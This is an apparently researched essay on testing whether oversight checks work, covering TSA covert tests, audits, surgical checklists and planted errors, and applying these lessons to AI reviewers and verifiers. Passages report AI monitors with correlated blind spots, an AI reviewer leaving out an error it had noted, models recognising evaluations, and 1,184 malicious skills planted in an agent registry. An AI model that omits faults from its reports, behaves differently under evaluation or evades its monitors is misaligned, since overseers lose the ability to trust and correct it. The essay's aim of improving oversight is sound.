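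His count measures whether institutions exist, not whether they work. Gujarat's old audit system had qualified auditors and compulsory rotation, so it would have scored well on such a count, yet its auditors missed most violations. Similarly, anyone could publish to OpenClaw's public registry of add-on skills without permission, and an attack placed 1,184 malicious skills in it. A registry can still be useful if it records who is responsible for each agent, just as the rule requiring a named signature on foreclosure papers gave Thomas Cox someone to question.

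Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a check that is modelled less on human institutions. He imagines buildings where separate agents represent tenants, owners and energy suppliers. A constitution would bind every agent, whoever built it, and would set the procedure for changing ordinary rules such as tariffs, which would be easier to amend than the constitution itself. A "digital twin," a computer model of the building that is separate from the agents, would enforce the constitution by testing each command before the building carries it out. If an agent tried to save money by turning off the heating in an occupied flat, the twin could predict that the temperature would fall below the legal minimum and block the command.

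Such a twin relies on physics and sensor readings instead of an agent's account of its actions. Its errors therefore seem less likely to match those of a language model, though faulty sensors could cause errors in both. The approach suits rules about physical quantities but would help little in deciding whether a benefit claim has merit. Ghoroghi offers it as a research agenda with 12 open questions, so its detection rate has not yet been measured.

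### Who checks the verifier?

Ghoroghi asks who would audit the verifier itself, how it should declare its margin of error, and what people could do when it wrongly blocked or allowed something. He argues that an imperfect verifier is far better than none, just as an imperfect court is better than no court. That is probably true if people treat the verifier as imperfect. But if they remove other safeguards because they have a verifier, they could end up worse off than without one, as Green argued about human reviewers.

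The verifier's wrongful blocks are easier to notice than its wrongful approvals. A tenant whose heating command it wrongly blocks will complain that evening. When it wrongly allows something, the harm may appear months later or fall on someone who does not know the verifier exists. An operator who adjusts the verifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient.

Adding another AI system to check the verifier may achieve little if it misses the same errors, and this overlap can be hard to detect. Hossain and colleagues relabelled some of their test cases so that a group of judges with a similar bias would be wrong together. As they relabelled more cases, majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Someone monitoring only that correlation would have concluded that the judges were becoming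 more independent.

If an agency leases both its agents and its auditor from the same company, the company has a reason to supply an auditor that finds little wrong, much like a Gujarat auditor who wanted to keep a client. Caputo recommends that governments write audit rights into their contracts, make it easy to switch suppliers, and consider building their own systems for the most important public functions.

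The chain of checkers has to end in evidence that none of the AI systems produced. In a building, that could be a thermometer reading. In a benefits agency, people could review a random sample of the decisions that the auditor did not flag. In the example above, 35,000 of those 947,000 decisions were faulty, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 37 faults, and reviewers who caught 60% of them would find about 22. That is enough to show that the auditor was missing many faults. At half an hour per decision, the review would take one person about 500 hours. The reviewers would have to start from the claimant's own documents, because if they read only the agent's summary, they could easily miss the same faults as the auditor.

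## How can anyone tell whether a check is real, and what makes it so?

A benefits agency could learn how much its AI auditor misses by reviewing a random sample of the decisions the auditor had passed. Oversight bodies more often report the number of reviews completed, the share of cases approved and the hours spent. These figures can look the same whether or not anyone is finding faults.

The time spent on a check can prove that it was empty. Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute and a half for each foreclosure file, which was not enough to verify one. But spending longer does not prove that a check was real, because a reviewer can spend a whole day on the wrong pages. Approval rates are also weak evidence, because they depend on the quality of the files as well as the skill of the reviewer. Counts of completed steps are weaker still. American airports taught screeners some changes in procedure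 with "read and sign" binders, which officers signed to confirm they had read each change. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, records officers' statements that this did not ensure they understood how to apply the changes. A complete set of signatures therefore did not show that screeners knew the new procedure.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a check is to plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches none. If the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the chance of missing all 20 is (1 − *d*)²⁰. That chance is about 5% when *d* is 14%, so the manager can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 14%. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 15%.

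Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who is rubber-stamping, but too few to compare two decent reviewers. If a reviewer catches 12 of the 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to 50–70%, and it takes about 400 errors to get within five points either way.

The manager also has to count false alarms. If Overseer B from the thousand-file example knew that the manager counted only planted errors, B could stop a random half of the files that seemed sound. B's detection rate would rise from 60% to 80%, but B would wrongly stop 494 sound files instead of 38.

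Planted errors also make faults more common, which itself helps reviewers find them, as it helped Evans and colleagues' radiologists. This seems to be partly because people look harder when there is more to find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. A test that plants an error in every third file will therefore overstate the reviewer's usual performance, so it is better to spread the errors thinly through normal work.

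AI reviewers are much easier to test than human ones. A manager can test one on thousands of planted errors in an afternoon, which avoids the problem of small samples. But the result applies only to the version tested, so the manager has to repeat the test after every update. The planted errors should be new, because the model may have seen published ones in training. They should also be as much like real mistakes as possible, since Teo and colleagues' system did far worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

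### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Some material should not contain planted errors, such as the file in a live court case. An alternative is **capture-recapture**, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Two reviewers examine the same material separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 real faults, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 faults, which suggests that B finds about half of all faults. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

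20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers have found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could make that estimate too low, and the true total could be as high as 36 or so.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a fault because A found it. Shared blind spots violate that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the material contains another 20 faults that neither reviewer has the expertise to recognise. Their lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, and the reviewers would have missed 25 faults instead of five.

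The estimate can be badly wrong for two language models with correlated errors. If two models each find 70 of 100 faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they will both find about 62 of the same faults. The formula would then give a total of just under 80. Since the models would have found 78 between them, a manager would conclude that about one fault remained, when 22 did.

It is therefore safest to treat the estimate as a minimum and to pair reviewers who are likely to miss different things, such as an engineer and an accountant, or a person and a model. Someone also has to confirm that each reported fault is real, because a false alarm on one reviewer's list raises the estimate.

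### Fake bombs at airports

Undercover testers use planted errors to check airport security, trying to carry guns or simulated bombs past the screeners. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) told the US Senate that the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, which he led, had conducted eight such audits since 2004. In 2015 its testers got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* (2015). The screeners' detection rate was 4%, and even allowing for chance, the true rate for such tests was probably no higher than 12%. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, according to WLRN's *Head Of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015).

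Two years later the failure rate was around 80%, according to a single unnamed ABC News source quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The lower rate may not mean that screening improved, since the tests could have been easier. The two figures also don't measure how often screeners miss an ordinary passenger's forgotten knife, because these testers were trying to find the limits of the system.

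The TSA also tests itself, and its results can depend on who does the testing. In 2015 a contractor repeated covert tests that local airport staff had been running, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. The TSA then had a headquarters team run some of the same scenarios as the local teams. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 of these tests from between October 2016 and March 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters team found lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the difference between the two teams' results was within the limit.

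GAO's staff learned how screeners could tell that a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener explained that officers often knew because staff hid the threats in the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run by the headquarters team. The TSA had been reporting the local pass rates to the White House budget office as a measure of how well its screeners performed.

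The TSA had in effect back-checked its own testers. Starting in fiscal year 2018, it also rated airport security directors partly on how closely local test results matched those of the headquarters team. This was sensible because it rewarded accurate tests instead of high scores.

A detection rate also covers only the faults somebody thought to plant. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through its express lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios these teams used the following year involved such a lane.

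X-ray machine operators are tested more continuously. **Threat image projection** is software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the operator spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives operators feedback, which they hardly ever get from real threats. TSA screeners who score below a monthly target have to take extra training. But GAO found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, and the missing results limited what the TSA could learn about its training. The software also tests only how well someone reads the screen, so an operator who scores well may still be bad at searching passengers.

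### From a finding to a decision

Even a perfect detection rate achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. A manager can measure whether people act on findings by tracing what happened to a random sample of them. The record for each should show who received it, what they decided and why, and whether the fault still appears when the test is repeated.

In a 2019 report, GAO also examined how the TSA handled the results of its own covert tests. Since 2015, the office that runs the more demanding tests had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process for resolving them. By September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already found that the agency could do more to fix what its covert tests revealed. According to GAO, the TSA added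 deadlines to the process after the 2019 report.

The nine unresolved findings may make the TSA look less active than it was. After the failures of 2015, about 98% of screeners completed an eight-hour course on threats, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) reports that the agency kept updating its training to address risks found in covert tests. But the 98% figure measures attendance, and at the time the TSA did not evaluate whether its courses improved the agency's results.

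A more recent finding did not even reach the people who had to act on it. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on during screening. Covert tests by its inspector general then raised doubts about whether scanners could detect threats in footwear. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The secretary at the time testified that all the report's recommendations had been implemented, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote to the TSA that his office had received no evidence of this. A month later Democratic senator Tammy Duckworth demanded an end to the policy because nobody had corrected the problem, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). Outsiders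 cannot judge how serious the weakness is while the finding is secret, but the inspector general's letters show that for more than five months he could not discuss it with the agency that would have to fix it.

The share of findings that lead to a change is also an imperfect measure. Some findings should not lead to one, because they are wrong or the fault is not worth fixing. A reviewer who wanted a high score could report only trivial faults that nobody would mind correcting, so the record should also show how serious each finding was.

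### The surgical checklist

Deaths are easier to count than missed faults, so hospitals can measure directly whether a new procedure helps. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation, for example to confirm the patient's identity and later to count the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing it in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

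In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues published the results for 101 hospitals in 2014. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario filled in the checklist without really doing the checks. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* blames a rapid rollout with little organised support. It contrasts Ontario with South Carolina, where a programme with sustained support reduced deaths by 22%. This is plausible, but hospitals in South Carolina chose whether to complete the programme, and those that did may have been improving anyway.

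Another explanation is that Ontario had less to gain, because its death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals. The 2009 results for individual hospitals, listed in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, partly fit this. Complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% at the hospital in the Philippines, but only from 12.4% to 8.0% at the one in England. However, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* found that patients' odds of dying fell by almost 30% at a Chilean hospital that already had high standards for its country.

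The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the change, with no control group, and the teams knew that researchers were watching. Or the Ontario study may have missed a real benefit, since it covered only the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, when teams were still learning to use it. Its margin of error ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but not the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

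Later evidence is just as mixed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% reduction in deaths, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. A study of 45,591 patients across Europe found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links checklist use to 62% fewer deaths, but teams may be more likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when more patients die anyway.

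How well teams use the checklist is probably part of the answer, but these studies cannot show how large a part. Nobody can tell from a record of completed checklists whether the team stopped to listen, and *Surgical checklists* notes that teams have sometimes not used the checklist as designed. A health service could find out by randomly assigning hospitals to a rollout with or without support and sending observers to a random sample of operations in both groups.

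A language model acting as a reviewer can also tick every item on a list without doing the checks, so it should have to quote the evidence for each one. Even instructions to do a real check may have limited effect, since the models that Alharbi told to cross-check a paper's claims still missed most of the planted errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy combines independent information with consequences for an overseer who misses something. In Gujarat's randomised experiment, a package with both elements greatly reduced false reports. The TSA's experience supports the use of independent information, because the same screeners got better results when people from their own airport ran the tests. Consequences are harder to get right. They raise *L*, the overseer's own loss from a miss in the inspection game, but severe punishment also gives reviewers a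 reason to stop sound files and managers a reason to warn staff about tests. The TSA applies a milder consequence to individual screeners, who must retrain before returning to work if they fail a covert test.

The evidence for random selection is stronger for measuring faults than for catching them. Gujarat's extra random inspections, for example, achieved little. But an overseer can learn how many faults there are among the cases nobody suspects only by sampling at random. An overseer with time for 100 close reviews might use 80 for suspicious cases and 20 for random ones.

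The case for fewer and deeper checks is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer has 100 hours for 1,000 files, 50 of them faulty. Spending six minutes on each file and catching 10% of the faults would find five. Spending half an hour on each of 200 random files and catching 60% of their faults would find about six. Spending five times as long on each file finds more faults only if the reviewer catches more than five times the share of faults in the files read. The deeper check also gives a better estimate of the total number of faults, but it leaves 800 files unread, which would be hard to accept if a fault in one of them could kill someone.

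Overseers sometimes need more time and staff, as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing did. But money alone may pay for more of the same superficial checks, and a larger staff will not help if it never receives the information it needs.

Evidence for protecting dissent comes almost entirely from individual disasters. These show that somebody often knew about the fault, but not that protecting them would have prevented the harm. FAA specialists objected to the rudder cable on the 737 MAX, but their managers overruled them. Protection would probably help more if managers also had to answer the technical objection in writing, and if the objector could take that answer to someone outside the management chain.

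Publication has similar support. It let Gerchick and colleagues find impossible figures in New York's bias audits, but it also gave employers a reason to withhold bad results. A security agency has to keep some details secret, because a list of weapons that screeners miss would help attackers, but it could still publish how many serious findings remain open and for how long.

Most of these remedies can work for AI reviewers too, with some changes.

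| Remedy | With a human reviewer | With an AI reviewer | How it can become a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | A second person examines the original without seeing the first report | The checker gets the source documents, not the working agent's summary | The second checker copies the first |
| Consequences for misses | Retraining, pay or duties depend on the measured detection rate | The supplier loses money or the contract | Managers warn staff before a test |
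| Random selection | Nobody can predict which files will get a close review | People draw the sample, not the AI system | Staff replace awkward cases in the sample |
| Fewer, deeper checks | The organisation drops reviews that never change a decision | The system spends more effort on risky cases and sends people fewer, better-supported flags | The number of reviews falls but their depth stays the same |
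| Time and staff | Each reviewer has a limit on files per day | The budget covers people to settle the flags as well as computing | New staff spend their time on forms |
| Protected dissent | Objections can bypass the reviewer's manager and must get a written answer | The checker's flags go into a log that the working agent cannot edit | Every objection gets the same standard reply |
| Publication | The organisation publishes detection rates and open findings | It publishes error rates for each version of the system | Long reports leave out the results |

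Consequences have to change the most when the reviewer is an AI. It does not lose pay when it misses a fault, so the loss has to fall on the company that supplies it or the manager who chose it. To protect dissent, an overseer should compare the AI's working notes with its final review, in case it left out an error it had noted, as happened in the *ProReviewer* study.

### What honest tests cost

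Planted errors take up time that reviewers could have spent on real work. BMJ reviewers spent unpaid hours on papers in which the journal had planted errors. The errors can also be dangerous if they are left in, so an organisation needs a separate list of them, kept by someone other than the reviewer, and a way to remove each one before anybody relies on the file. Threat image projection avoids this danger because the bomb exists only on the screen.

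Secret tests can also damage trust, because a reviewer who discovers one may reasonably feel that the organisation set out to catch people instead of helping them. Telling staff that tests will happen, but not when, reduces this resentment and may make them more careful all year. The organisation should also decide beforehand whether it is testing the person or the process. If every reviewer misses the same planted error because the form puts the relevant figure on page 40, punishing them will not fix the problem.

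People who face a test will look for ways around it, as the screeners who recognised the test bag did. ICML's reviewers could find the hidden instruction meant to reveal their use of language models. Some models can recognise when someone is evaluating them, so AI reviewers may not need to look for such clues. The TSA's more demanding testing office guards against evasion well. It tells an airport's security director only just before a test begins, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round, before word can spread. It also decides in advance which results it will exclude, so that nobody can drop an embarrassing one later.

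These precautions have to be maintained, because a test can become a formality just as the check it measures can. After each failure, testers on the TSA's headquarters team had to record whether the screener had lacked knowledge, lacked skill or not taken the procedure seriously enough. In most of the failures that GAO's staff watched, the testers chose the same cause, which they said was their default once they had ruled out the other two. A 2017 evaluation had already found that testers were unsure what the three categories meant. The TSA began writing better guidance, then suspended the work because it was about to move the programme to another office.
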